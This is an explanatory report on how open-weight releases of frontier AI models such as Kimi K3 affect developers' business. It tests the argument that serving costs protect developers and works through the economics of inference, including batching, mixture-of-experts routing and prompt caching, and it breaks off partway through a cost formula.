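# Open-weight releases of frontier AI models and their effect on developers' business

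## What does a developer give away when it publishes a model's weights?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model that anyone can download and run. Its developer posts the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, on a public site such as Hugging Face. A closed model stays on computers that the developer or its chosen partners control, and customers can only send it requests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models closed. Moonshot AI in China and Mistral in France publish theirs, and Meta publishes some models and keeps others closed.

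Training a large model is expensive, so publishing its weights looks like a strange way to do business. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* quotes Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, as saying at the end of 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." A year later, Amazon published the weights of one of its own large models.

One reply to Garman, the serving-cost argument, is that releasing weights for free does the developer little commercial harm, because running a very large model cheaply, quickly and reliably is still hard even for people who have the weights. To judge this argument, we need to know what a release includes and whose business it might hurt.

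### Releases from Llama to Ergo

Researchers shared weights long before anyone sold access to a model. RedMonk, a firm that analyses the software industry, traces the practice back to AlexNet, an image-recognition model of 2012. OpenAI broke with it in 2019, when it held back the weights of its language model GPT-2 for nine months. The main releases since then:

- February 2023: Meta releases Llama, at first only to researchers who apply for it.
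- January 2025: DeepSeek, a Chinese company, releases R1, which reasons step by step before it answers.
- July 2025: Moonshot releases Kimi K2.
- August 2025: OpenAI releases gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2.
- 27 July 2026: Moonshot releases Kimi K3, a download of 1.56 terabytes according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.
- 15 October 2026: Meta releases Muse Spark Open, which it describes in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).
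- Late October 2026: Mistral releases the weights of Large 4, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.
- 1 December 2026: Amazon (2026) releases Ergo, a model for software engineering and other long tasks.

### One request, from customer to answer

Kimi K3 is a convenient example because several companies sold it from the start. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, which are the individual numbers in a model.

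Suppose a law firm wants K3 to summarise a 7,500-word contract. The firm's software sends the text through an API, an interface that lets a program send requests to another company's model. The receiving system splits the text into tokens, the units of text that models process and sellers charge for. A token is roughly three quarters of an English word, so the contract is about 10,000 tokens long.

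The system then begins serving, or inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. It must already hold the weights in memory, spread over many chips because no single chip has room for them. It runs the contract through the model and produces the answer one token at a time, feeding each new token back in before computing the next. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of it consists of small sub-networks (experts), and it uses only a few of them for each token. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's public description page, the system picks 16 of 896 experts for each token and uses about 104 billion of the 2.8 trillion parameters. The other parameters are not used for that token but must stay available for the next.

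Moonshot's K3 writes out its reasoning before every answer. Suppose a firm has it summarize a 10,000-token contract, and the reasoning and summary together take 2,000 tokens. When the weights came out, Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so the firm would pay three cents for the contract and three cents for the reasoning and summary.

Who gets the six cents depends on where the firm sent its request. If it used Moonshot's own API, Moonshot collects the money, pays for chips, electricity and staff, and can put the rest towards the cost of training. The firm could instead have used a host, a company that runs models on its own or rented hardware and sells access to them. Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open lists several hosts, including Together AI, Fireworks AI, Baseten and Groq. The host would then keep the six cents and bear the costs, and Moonshot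 would receive nothing unless its licence required that host to make a separate deal.

Many customers reach hosts through a gateway, a service that passes requests on to many models and sellers. On the day the weights appeared, Willison found seven providers of K3 on the gateway OpenRouter, most of them charging exactly Moonshot's price. The law firm could also host K3 itself, on hardware that it controls. It would then pay whoever sells or rents it the machines, and nobody would earn anything per token.

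The developer of a closed model runs it or decides who else may, so the developer can take a share of every sale. When it publishes a model's weights, it gives up that control, but only over that model.

### What the download contains and what stays behind

Moonshot released K3's weights with code, a licence and a full technical report. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that the company also released parts of its serving software. These included attention kernels, which are small programs that carry out some of the heaviest calculations on the chip, and a library that moves data between experts on different chips. Meta's Muse Spark Open also came with its own kernels, along with tools for further training, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Both releases are somewhat at odds with the serving-cost argument,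 because a developer that relied on serving staying hard would have reason to keep such software to itself.

A developer that publishes a model's weights almost never releases the training data, and it keeps the hardware. Mistral trained Large 4 for about two months on 4,000 Nvidia processors in its own European data centres, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. Hardware can also affect how easily others can use the weights. Amazon tuned Ergo for chips it designs itself, and a TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) said it was unclear how easily other companies could run the model at first.

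The developer also keeps its customers, at least on the day of release, and the staff who support them. Moonshot built its API to accept requests in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so those companies' customers can easily try K3. But independent hosts commonly accept the same formats, so Moonshot's customers can leave almost as easily. Contracts, trust and habit probably keep more customers from leaving than the software does.

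A developer can publish one model's weights and withhold its successor's. Patience (2026) points out in *Edition 15* that Meta released Muse Wonder, a stronger model that it kept closed, three days before it published Muse Spark Open. Several developers have switched between open and closed releases. The Muse Spark line began as a closed product in April, when Fortune (2026) reported that only selected partners would get access through an API. OpenAI published GPT-2, kept GPT-3 closed and returned to open weights with gpt-oss.

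A developer can also keep a head start by publishing the weights some time after it announces the model. RedMonk finds that Chinese developers typically wait 10 to 14 days, while American ones often wait a hundred days or more, if they publish at all. It thinks most of the delay is now commercially motivated, whereas it used to come from safety reviews. Mistral waited about three weeks, while it tested its model with developers, security specialists and government authorities and trained it further, and then released the improved weights. Until the weights are published, the developer decides who sells the model, and even a few weeks of that control have some value because models become outdated within months.

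A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, observes that nobody can close or effectively contain a model once it is open. The developer can stop updating the model or put stricter terms on the next one, but copies that people have already downloaded will keep working.

### Why open weight does not mean open source

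Companies and journalists often call these models open source, but very few meet the definition of open-source AI published by the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. The AI definition requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. To make this practical, the developer must also release the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer need not release all the data, since some, such as medical records, cannot legally be made public.

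The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* reports that when volunteers tested its definition of open source AI on existing models, the research models OLMo and Pythia passed, while Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. The best-known releases of 2026 also fall short. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe.

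In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) said the meanings of "open source" and "open weights" were contested and proposed a scale of openness. RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* (2026) describes its four tiers. The top two are open source AI with open data and open source AI without it. The third is "open weights", for models under a standard open-source licence, and the fourth is "weights available", for models whose licence restricts what people may do with them. All 40 current models that RedMonk placed on the scale fell in the lower two tiers, split evenly between them. In ordinary use, "open-weight" covers both of these tiers.

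Withholding the training data and code matters more to a developer's business than what the release is called. A competitor with the weights can run the model and adapt it, but without the data and code it cannot repeat the training, correct a mistake made early in training, or produce the model's successor in the same way.

### Two businesses that a release can hurt

Publishing K3's weights puts Moonshot's own business at risk first, because Moonshot sells access to K3 and now other companies do too.

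The second loss falls on rivals that keep their models closed. According to RedMonk, K3 costs roughly half as much as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and a third as much as its Fable 5, the closed models it competed with in the summer of 2026. If the law firm switches from Claude, Anthropic's model family, to K3, Anthropic loses the sale whether the six cents go to Moonshot or to an independent host. A few years ago, CSET raised the possibility that people might use open models instead of paying for closed ones, which would reduce developers' revenue and discourage them from investing in research.

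People who say that publishing weights is commercially harmless often fail to separate the effect on the developer that publishes them from the effect on its closed competitors. The serving-cost argument applies differently to each. If K3 is so hard to serve that only Moonshot does it well, Moonshot keeps its customers, but Anthropic still faces a cheaper competitor. If K3 is easy to serve, competition between hosts pushes its price towards the bare cost of running it, and both Moonshot and Anthropic may lose as a result. Difficulty in serving protects closed developers only if nobody, including Moonshot, can offer the open model cheaply and well.

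Patience argues that Meta makes no money directly from either Muse Wonder or Muse Spark Open, so it had few sales of the open model to lose. But he also expects the free model to be good enough for many of the buyers Meta needs for its closed model. On that view, the release hurts Meta as well as other developers of closed models.

### Four kinds of commercial harm

"Harm" can mean at least four things here. A developer may sell fewer tokens than it otherwise would. It may have to lower its prices. Its margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving its models, may shrink. Or investors may decide that the company is worth less.

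An invented example helps separate the first three, which are easy to confuse. A developer sells 100 billion output tokens a month at $15 per million, and they cost $6 per million to serve. Then a good open-weight model comes out.

| What happens | Tokens sold | Price per million | Revenue | Serving cost | Left over | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 100 billion | $15 | $1.50m | $0.60m | $0.90m | 60% |
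| Lost volume | 70 billion | $15 | $1.05m | $0.42m | $0.63m | 60% |
| Lower price | 100 billion | $10 | $1.00m | $0.60m | $0.40m | 40% |
| Higher cost at the old price | 100 billion | $15 | $1.50m | $0.90m | $0.60m | 40% |

In the second row, the developer loses almost a third of its sales but keeps the same margin, assuming it can get rid of the hardware it no longer needs. If the machines sit idle, the margin falls too. In the last row, price and volume stay the same, but the margin falls because the developer has kept its customers by offering them a better model that costs more to run. Prices alone would not reveal this change. Conversely, a price cut does not reduce margins when the cost of serving falls equally fast.

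Lost sales are hard to detect because demand for AI has grown so quickly that a developer's sales can rise every quarter and still fall short of what they would have been without open competitors. Rising revenue is therefore weak evidence that a release did no harm.

A company's value depends on its expected profits, so it can change before any customer leaves. DeepSeek released the weights of an impressive model at Christmas 2024, and RedMonk recalls that 33 days later the chipmaker Nvidia lost more than half a trillion dollars in market value. Much of Nvidia's value rested on the expectation that AI companies would keep buying more and more of its chips, and investors briefly doubted this. The fall was temporary, but closed developers face the same kind of doubt. Patience reports that some investors valued Anthropic at $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion in October 2026, on revenue of $16.8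 billion in the third quarter. That is more than twenty times a year's sales at that rate, a price that makes sense only if profits grow for years. The valuation would fall if investors came to believe that open-weight models will limit what Anthropic can charge.

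## Why might publishing weights do little harm to a developer's business?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the serving-cost argument most clearly. In an interview for the Big Technology Podcast of 30 July 2025, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz told him that others worried open models might one day become good enough for Anthropic's customers to switch from Claude. Amodei thought this was the wrong thing to worry about.

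### What Amodei said in 2025

In Big Technology Podcast's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei called open source a "red herring" (transcript from The Singju Post, 2025). He said that when a competitor releases a model, he asks only whether it is better than Anthropic's at the things that matter. He did not think it mattered that DeepSeek's model was open. He was speaking off the cuff, and the exchange lasts less than four minutes, according to the episode's chapter list.

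One reason he gave was that investors were applying ideas from earlier technologies, such as commoditisation, in which competing products become so alike that they sell on price alone. The Decoder highlighted this point in its report of the interview. He also said that nobody can see inside a model the way a programmer can read source code, so outsiders can't pool their improvements as they do with open-source software. Fortune (2025) reported this as his reason for using the phrase "red herring".

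Amodei also argued that someone has to host an open model in the cloud, and that big models are "hard to do inference on". He added that closed developers were starting to offer many of the things people want weights for. Kantrowitz pressed him again, asking what would happen if the model were free and cheap to run. "It's not free," Amodei replied, because someone still has to run it and make it fast.

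That reply addresses whether open models are free, but not whether they are cheap, and a customer who pays by the token cares mostly about price. The point about seeing inside models is true, but it concerns how open models improve. A law firm can save money by replacing a closed model with an open one even if nobody understands how either works.

### The argument in five premises

Put in order, the argument runs like this:

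1. A model's weights are useless until someone serves the model.
2. Serving a frontier model well takes scarce hardware and skill.
3. Few rivals have the hardware and the skill.
4. Closed developers can offer much of what weights allow, such as fine-tuning.
5. So customers choose a model for its quality and price, and don't care whether it is open.

The conclusion is that publishing weights does little commercial harm.

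Amodei said something close to each premise except the third, that few companies can serve a big model. He mentioned the people who host models on the cloud as a familiar part of the business. But the argument needs the third premise, because if many companies can serve an open model well, the difficulty of serving it doesn't protect the developer's business.

CueCloud's *Why Open-Source Models Haven't Killed the Big Dogs* makes a similar case. Its writer founded a start-up that sells AI computing, and so gains if customers believe that serving models is hard. The founder argues that most companies want a service that answers the text they send and keeps working when traffic surges or a chip fails. The founder estimates that a company running a mid-sized model for fifty heavy users would pay about four times the basic chip rent once it added a backup, half an engineer's time and other expenses.

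### Hard for a customer, routine for a host

The first premise is true for the business of selling answers. A customer can sometimes gain from weights without running them, for example by threatening to switch from Anthropic to an open model unless it gets a discount. But that threat works only if somebody could run the open model for the customer.

The second premise is also true for most customers. The law firm that wants contracts summarised would be foolish to buy racks of processors and run Kimi K3 itself, but it can use a host instead. The host hires engineers once and spreads their pay over thousands of customers. Because those customers are busy at different hours, its machines stand idle less often than the law firm's would. CueCloud's founder concedes this and says that Fireworks AI, Baseten and Together AI have already taken on most of the work. The founder thinks closed developers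 are in real danger once open models are good enough, easy to use through such hosts and clearly cheaper.

The argument therefore depends heavily on the third premise, which looks weak. Seven providers were selling K3 on the day its weights came out. Some may have been slow or unreliable, but two or three competent hosts with spare machines can start a price war. If chips are so scarce that every host is full, none has a reason to cut its price, and the third premise holds until more chips arrive.

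Skill may give a developer a longer-lasting advantage than hardware does. Amodei said in the same interview that Anthropic keeps finding improvements that make its models about 50% more efficient, and that the work of optimising inference had only begun. A developer that keeps such methods secret can keep running its models more efficiently than the hosts do. This lead is harder to keep when engineers change jobs and when developers such as Moonshot and Meta publish serving software along with their weights.

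### Only a difference in cost protects a seller

If serving a model is expensive, it is expensive for the developer as well as for independent hosts. Suppose Moonshot can serve a million output tokens for $6 and the best independent host can do it for $7, including a normal profit. The host will sell at any price above $7, so Moonshot can't charge much more than that without losing customers, except those who prefer to deal with the developer. Moonshot would keep about $1 of every $7, a margin of 14%.

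If the model were twice as hard to serve, costing Moonshot $12 and the best host $14, customers would pay double, but Moonshot's margin would still be 14%. If *d* is the developer's cost and *h* is the best host's, the margin can't be much higher than (*h* − *d*) / *h*, which is zero when the two costs are equal, however expensive the model is to serve. Moonshot therefore gains from the difficulty only if it handles it better than the hosts do.

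The sum is different for a closed developer such as Anthropic, because the hosts are selling another company's model. The most it can charge is the price of the open model, plus whatever customers would pay for better answers, plus what it would cost them to switch. Say the open model sells for $7 per million tokens, the better answers are worth $6 and avoiding a switch is worth $2. Anthropic can then charge up to $15. If a new open release is nearly as good, so that Claude's better answers are worth only $1, the limit drops to $10. With serving costs of $6, Anthropic would have $4 left per million tokens instead of $9, although nobody's serving costs have changed. (This assumes that both models need the same number of tokens for a job, which is often untrue.)

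High serving costs help Anthropic a little because they raise the price of the open model. But Anthropic has large models to serve too, and if chips are scarce for the hosts, they are also scarce for Anthropic. Its main protection is the $6 that customers will pay for better answers, which has little to do with how hard the models are to serve. That fits what Amodei said about judging competitors by whether their models are good.

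Amodei used made-up figures to explain why AI companies lose money. A model costs $100 million to train and earns $200 million the next year, but by then the company is spending $1 billion on the next model. Each model is profitable, but the company loses money overall. If progress stopped, Amodei said, the company could stop training and would probably have a viable business with the models it had. Kantrowitz pointed out that open models could then catch up, and asked what would happen if they did. In the pricing example, Anthropic's maximum price would fall to $9, and only the cost of switching would keep it above the open model's price. The argument that "it's not free" does not address this problem. Amodei put the chance that models would stop improving within two years at 20% to 25%.

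### What closed developers can't offer

Fine-tuning, the example in the fourth premise, means training a finished model further on a customer's own examples, so that it drafts letters in a firm's house style, for instance. A closed developer can sell this as a service, in which the customer supplies the examples and gets a private version of the model without holding the weights. For many customers, this is probably enough. Amodei said that Anthropic was also looking at ways to let customers inspect activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes on the way to an answer, so in 2025 that part of the premise was still a plan.

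A closed developer can't offer customers a model they can keep using without its permission. Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a company that makes coding tools, from its best models on learning that OpenAI was going to buy it, as Kantrowitz reminded Amodei at the start of the interview. Governments can interrupt access too. The Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. According to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026), the restriction helped prompt the British government to study what losing the leading American models would do to Britain's economy.

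A company with its own copy of an open model is safe from this. Some customers will pay for that security or accept a somewhat worse model to get it. These customers value openness in itself, so the fifth premise is false for them.

### Customers who don't care about openness

Most customers probably choose by quality and price. But open weights affect the price because, as CueCloud's founder points out, several hosts can sell the same DeepSeek model and undercut one another.

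Openness can also bring a model to customers who would never have bought it from its developer. Many American banks would refuse to send documents to DeepSeek's servers in China, but they might well use a DeepSeek model that an American company hosts in the United States. If DeepSeek had kept the model closed, Anthropic would not have had to compete with it for those banks. Amodei's remark that DeepSeek's openness didn't matter is therefore hard to accept, even if the banks never think about openness.

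A competitor that releases open models may not need to make money from them. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst says that Nvidia can offer powerful open models at low cost because its main aim is to sell chips, and that this could put pressure on Anthropic's prices. Nvidia has a reason to publish weights because every host that serves the models needs chips.

Customers of closed developers find it troublesome to leave. According to CueCloud's founder, models differ in how they use tools and follow instructions, so a customer that switches has to rewrite prompts, repeat its tests and perhaps go through another security review. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analysts' note for investors, argues that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, protects the company because customers have built it into their software pipelines and compliance procedures. PitchBook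 estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months, and expects switching costs to last longer. It also warns that Anthropic depends heavily on the coding market.

The trouble of switching is a better defence of Anthropic than the serving-cost argument, but the two are separate, because switching would be just as troublesome if anyone could serve a frontier model on a laptop. So if customers stay with Claude after a strong open release, that alone does not show that serving costs kept them there.

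### Which developer did Amodei mean?

Amodei was defending a closed developer against other companies' open models, so his argument gives little reason to think that a developer could publish its own weights without losing sales. After a release, customers could get exactly the same model from a host, so the developer could no longer keep them by offering better answers, and they could switch much more easily. Its only remaining advantages would be its name, its contracts and any lead in serving the model.

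Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in a 2024 letter about the company's Llama models that selling access to models "isn't our business model" (quoted by AI for Less Suffering, a website that catalogues claims about AI). Releasing Llama therefore did not undercut Meta's revenue "like it does for closed providers", he said (quoted in Fortune, 2025). His argument assumes that a company that relies on API sales would lose revenue by publishing its models, which would happen only if other companies could host them well. The argument also covers less of Meta's business than it did, since Meta had its own API by August 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported its plan to open Muse Spark 1.2.

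Some closed developers have acted as though open models were no great threat. In July 2026, Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). This is weak evidence, because signing a letter takes little effort and Google also earns money by renting out computers on which customers can run open models.

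### Owners of computing power

A year after the interview, Amodei made a related point in an argument about political power. The investor Gavin Baker had said on the All-In podcast that, according to people he trusted, Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. Anthropic called this nonsense. Baker then argued, in TechFeed's summary, that if AI is dangerous, society can either leave it to a few companies and politicians or spread it as widely as possible.

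Amodei replied on X on 15 August 2026 that Baker's choice was a false one and that fair institutions can also spread power. He argued that AI tends to concentrate power because of scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve as developers put more resources into them. Open weights help somewhat, he wrote, but they "shift the concentration somewhat to those with the most compute and chips", by which he meant roughly the frontier developers and perhaps hardware suppliers.

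David Sacks, the podcast's co-host and formerly Donald Trump's adviser on AI, replied that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize". Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, had taken a similar view in July, comparing AI to railways and electricity and asking who would get to build with it. Sacks was arguing about who should control AI, and did not rebut Amodei's claim about chips.

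If Anthropic refuses to serve a customer, that customer can't get Claude, whereas a customer refused K3 by one host can go to another. There may be few owners of large data centres, but they compete with one another, and a customer with several suppliers is less dependent than a customer with one.

Amodei's post also does not fit well with what he said in 2025. If open weights shift power towards the owners of chips, openness matters commercially, because those owners gain at the expense of developers that depend on them, as Anthropic partly does. In the interview, Amodei spoke of the data centres Anthropic was building with Amazon, whose cloud service also offered Meta's Llama models. Amazon can earn money from its computers whichever model customers choose, but Anthropic earns nothing when they choose Llama.

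Elsewhere in the post, Amodei defended a proposal to slow down the very best models while others catch up. He wrote that this would hurt the frontier companies' business interests and help challengers, including open-weight models, so he does regard those models as competitors. He had also softened his claim that "It's not free" by then, since a July statement from Anthropic said safe open models cost nothing "besides the compute needed to run them".

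### What would confirm or refute each premise

The argument needs the step in the last row of the table, which Amodei did not defend. Even if all five premises were true, a release could harm closed developers by adding a good, cheap competitor.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Weights are useless until someone serves the model | Companies gain from an open model only by running it or paying a host | Companies use weights they never serve to win discounts or build their own products |
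| 2. Serving well takes scarce hardware and skill | New hosts need months to match the developer's speed, reliability and cost | Hosts match the developer within days, using public software |
| 3. Few rivals have the hardware and skill | One or two sellers handle almost all use of each large open model, at prices well above cost | Many hosts sell the model at the same quality, and prices fall towards cost |
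| 4. Closed developers can offer much of what weights allow | Customers who want a customised model get it from closed developers and stay | Customers leave to keep data in-house or to avoid losing access |
| 5. Customers choose by quality and price | Customers move between open and closed models as rankings and prices change | Customers pay more, or accept worse answers, to have an open model |
| Missing step: a release adds no serious competitor | Closed developers keep their prices, margins and share of spending after strong open releases | Closed developers cut prices faster than their costs fall, or lose share to open models |

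## What does it take to serve a very large model cheaply?

Summarising the law firm's contract costs very little if K3's chips are processing hundreds of other requests at the same time, but a great deal if it is their only request. Most of the engineering work in serving a model goes into keeping the chips busy with many requests without making any one customer wait too long. The second premise of the serving-cost argument, that serving a model cheaply takes scarce hardware and skill, depends on how hard it is to do both.

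### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A serving system handles the request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it can read the contract's 10,000 tokens in parallel because it has all of them from the start. This keeps the chips busy with arithmetic. In the second, it has to write the 2,000 tokens of reasoning and summary one at a time. The chips have to fetch the weights from memory again for each new token, and they finish the arithmetic long before the next weights arrive. So memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data out of its memory, limits how fast the system writes.

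The remedy is to fetch the weights once and use them for the next token of many customers' answers. The requests that share a fetch in this way form a batch. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, built a mathematical model of what this saves. In its simplest case, with one chip and short prompts,

time per token = max( *pN* / *M* , 2*NB* / *C* )

where *N* is the number of parameters, *p* the bytes that each one takes up, *M* the memory bandwidth, *B* the number of requests in the batch and *C* the calculations that the chip can do per second. The left-hand term is the time to fetch the weights, and the right-hand term is the time for the arithmetic. The chip does both at once, so the slower of them sets the pace. Dividing the result by *B* gives the chip time that each token uses.

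For example, Llama 3 70B, an older Meta model, has 70 billion parameters, which take up 70 gigabytes when stored at one byte each. A single Nvidia H100 can read 3.3 terabytes a second from its memory, and Erdil assumes it rents for $2 an hour. Reading all the parameters takes 21 milliseconds and produces one token per customer, so each customer gets about 47 tokens a second. A customer using the chip alone would have to pay about $12 per million tokens to cover the rent. With 100 customers in the batch, each would get the same speed and the cost would fall to 12 cents.

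Larger batches stop saving money at a size of about 300, where the arithmetic takes as long as fetching the model's weights. Beyond that, a bigger batch only slows responses for everyone, and the operator does better to start a second copy of the model on other chips. On this account, a seller with enormous traffic has no lower cost per token than one with enough traffic to keep a single copy full.

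### What speed costs

Large models need many chips, and these have to exchange results several times in each layer, or stage, that a token passes through. Adding chips reduces the time spent reading weights from memory, because each chip holds a smaller share of them, but the exchanges take longer. Erdil finds that adding chips beyond a certain number, 24 for Llama 3 70B, makes the model slower. With short prompts, waiting for other chips slows fast serving more than reading from memory does, and doubling the memory bandwidth alone would cut the time per token by only about 20%.

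An operator can serve each user faster by running smaller batches, but the cost per token rises steeply. In Erdil's fuller version of the model, which includes the links between chips, DeepSeek-V3 runs on 54 H100s in batches of 247 and gives each user 116 tokens a second at $1.10 per million tokens. The fastest possible setup serves a single user on 14 chips at 215 tokens a second. At the same rent, that costs about $36 per million, more than thirty times as much for not quite twice the speed.

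Erdil's model assumes ideal software running on chips now two generations old, so it is better for understanding the trade-off than for pricing K3. Still, it roughly matched the speeds and prices of real hosts in 2024. It also explains why sellers charge more for output than for input. Erdil estimates that chips do three to five times as much useful arithmetic per second when processing input as when generating output, and Moonshot charges five times as much for K3's output as for its input.

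### Fitting Kimi K3 into memory

Moonshot AI trained K3 to work with most of its parameters stored in four bits, or half a byte, each. Storing all 2.8 trillion parameters that way would take 1.4 terabytes. The download is 1.56 terabytes, partly because each block of 32 numbers needs a shared scaling factor. Moonshot also keeps some parts at higher precision, including the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones, and the two shared experts, which process every token.

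Nvidia sells its B200 accelerators, chips built for AI calculations, in servers of eight. One server has 1,536 gigabytes of memory, about 25 gigabytes too little to hold K3's weights. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of the free serving program vLLM, therefore gives the minimum as sixteen B200s or eight of the newer B300s. Eight B300s have 2,304 gigabytes, which leaves about 93 gigabytes per chip once the weights are loaded.

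The system needs that space to keep a record of every conversation. An ordinary model stores a set of numbers for each token it has read or written, and uses all of them to generate each new one. Erdil estimates that Mistral Large 2, an older model, needs 360 kilobytes per token. A conversation of 100,000 tokens then takes 36 gigabytes, which the chips must read again for each new token. Batching does not help because no two customers share a conversation. On H100s at $2 an hour, that reading alone costs about $6 per million output tokens.

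Moonshot designed K3 to avoid most of this. Only 24 of its 93 layers keep a growing record. The other 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary and overwrites it as the conversation goes on. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that in SGLang, another free serving program, the growing record takes about 27 kilobytes per token and the fixed part takes about 54 megabytes on each of eight chips. The law firm's contract and its summary would take up less than 0.4 gigabytes of a chip, and a coding job of 142,000 tokens would take nearly 4 gigabytes.

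In the simplest arrangement, every chip keeps a full copy of the growing record, so eight B300s could hold at most about two dozen such coding jobs. LMSYS found a way to split each record across the chips, token by token, which gives about 7.9 times as much room on the same hardware.

Eight chips can run K3, but not at the lowest cost. In its launch post, Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more accelerators joined by fast links. With 64, each chip would need to hold only 14 of the 896 experts in a layer, which leaves more room for conversations and so allows larger batches. The links need to be fast because, in nearly every layer, tokens travel to the chips that hold their experts and back. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per Dollar* compares B300s with GB300s, which Nvidia sells in racks of 72 tightly linked chips. Either chip costs a large owner about $2.30 an hour. When each user gets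 154 tokens a second, K3 costs $0.30 per million tokens on the B300s and $0.19 on the GB300s.

### Why sparse models reward scale

K3 uses only 16 of the 896 experts in a layer for each token, but different tokens use different experts. When the batch grows, the chips have to fetch more experts.

If each token's experts are a random draw, the expected number of experts that a batch of *B* tokens touches in each layer is

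896 × (1 − (1 − 16/896)^*B*)

Each expert has a 16 in 896 chance of processing a given token, so the chance that it processes none of the *B* tokens in a batch is (1 − 16/896)^*B*. Erdil applies the same reasoning to all mixture-of-experts models.

| Tokens in the batch | Experts fetched per layer | Experts fetched per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 64 | 613 | 9.6 |
| 256 | 887 | 3.5 |
| 1,024 | 896 | 0.9 |
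| 4,096 | 896 | 0.2 |

A batch of 64 tokens cuts the weights fetched per token by a factor of 64 in a model without experts, but by only 40% in K3, because the 64 tokens together use more than two thirds of the experts. Increasing the batch from 64 to 1,024 tokens cuts the weights fetched per token by a further factor of 11, because the chips are soon fetching nearly every expert and each extra token adds almost no fetching.

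Each expert in K3 processes on average one token in 56. An H100 runs most cheaply when each expert has about 300 tokens to process, which would require a batch of nearly 17,000 tokens. Newer chips and four-bit weights change that figure, and memory for conversations usually runs out before the batch gets that large, but a sparse model still needs many more simultaneous customers than a dense one to be cheap to serve.

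Routing is not random in practice, so the tokens in a batch may favour the same experts. The chips then fetch fewer experts, but those holding the popular ones fall behind while the rest wait. Large batches even out the load. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX* found that, for another open-weight model, none of the best setups for generating tokens spread the experts over separate chips. It suggests there were probably too few simultaneous requests to balance the load.

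### Reusing what the system has already read

Much of K3's traffic comes from coding agents, programs that work through a task in many steps. At each step, the agent resends the whole conversation with a little added at the end. With prompt caching, the serving system keeps its record of the earlier part, so it only has to process the addition.

*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduced a benchmark built from recorded coding sessions. According to vLLM (2026), the median session has 43 turns, and the median request has 142,000 tokens of input and only 444 of output. A system can reuse more than 96% of the input from its cache.

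Moonshot charges $0.30 per million tokens for input already in its cache, a tenth of its normal price. At these prices, a request of median length costs about 43 cents without caching. With 96% of the input cached, it costs about 6.5 cents, of which less than one cent is for the output. A host that forgot to turn on caching would do many times the work for the same answer. This is an easy mistake with K3 because vLLM leaves caching off by default for this model.

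K3's design makes caching harder to build. An ordinary record only grows, so a system can cut it at any point and reuse the part before the cut. K3's fixed-size summary changes with every token and can't be run backwards, so a serving program has to save copies as it goes. Too many copies fill the memory, while too few force the program to reread long stretches of text. vLLM saves a copy at the end of each prompt, where the next request is likely to pick up, and can also save copies at regular intervals, such as every 32,000 tokens. It saves another at the end of any other passage that appears a second time, such as a company's standard instructions. Moonshot helped design this system and contributed code, so outside hosts received the caching code with the weights.

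### Separate machines for reading and writing

A long prompt can delay other users' answers. *Kimi K3 from day zero*, an account by the small host Umans of getting the model running, describes a pause of about 22 seconds between two tokens when a single server both read prompts and wrote answers. Splitting the reading into small pieces and mixing them in with the writing cut the longest pause to 1.26 seconds.

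Larger operators use separate groups of machines to read prompts and write answers. The reading group sends its record of each conversation to the writing group over a fast network. The operator can then configure each group for its task and adjust their relative sizes as traffic changes. LMSYS divides K3's layers among eight chips for reading, so that pieces of a prompt move through them as on an assembly line. This lets each machine read up to 1.7 times as much.

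Umans tested the separation on two servers with eight B300s each. With 64 requests running at once, the pair generated 1,163 tokens a second in total, and every user still received at least 32 a second. A single server doing both jobs generated 552 a second with 16 requests. Output per chip was about equal in the two arrangements, but separation kept each user's speed steady when many were using the system.

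### What 64 accelerators cost

Suppose a host rents chips at *r* dollars an hour, each chip can produce *q* tokens a second when fully busy, and paying work fills a share *u* of that capacity, its utilisation. Then

cost per million tokens = 1,000,000 × *r* / (3,600 × *q* × *u*)

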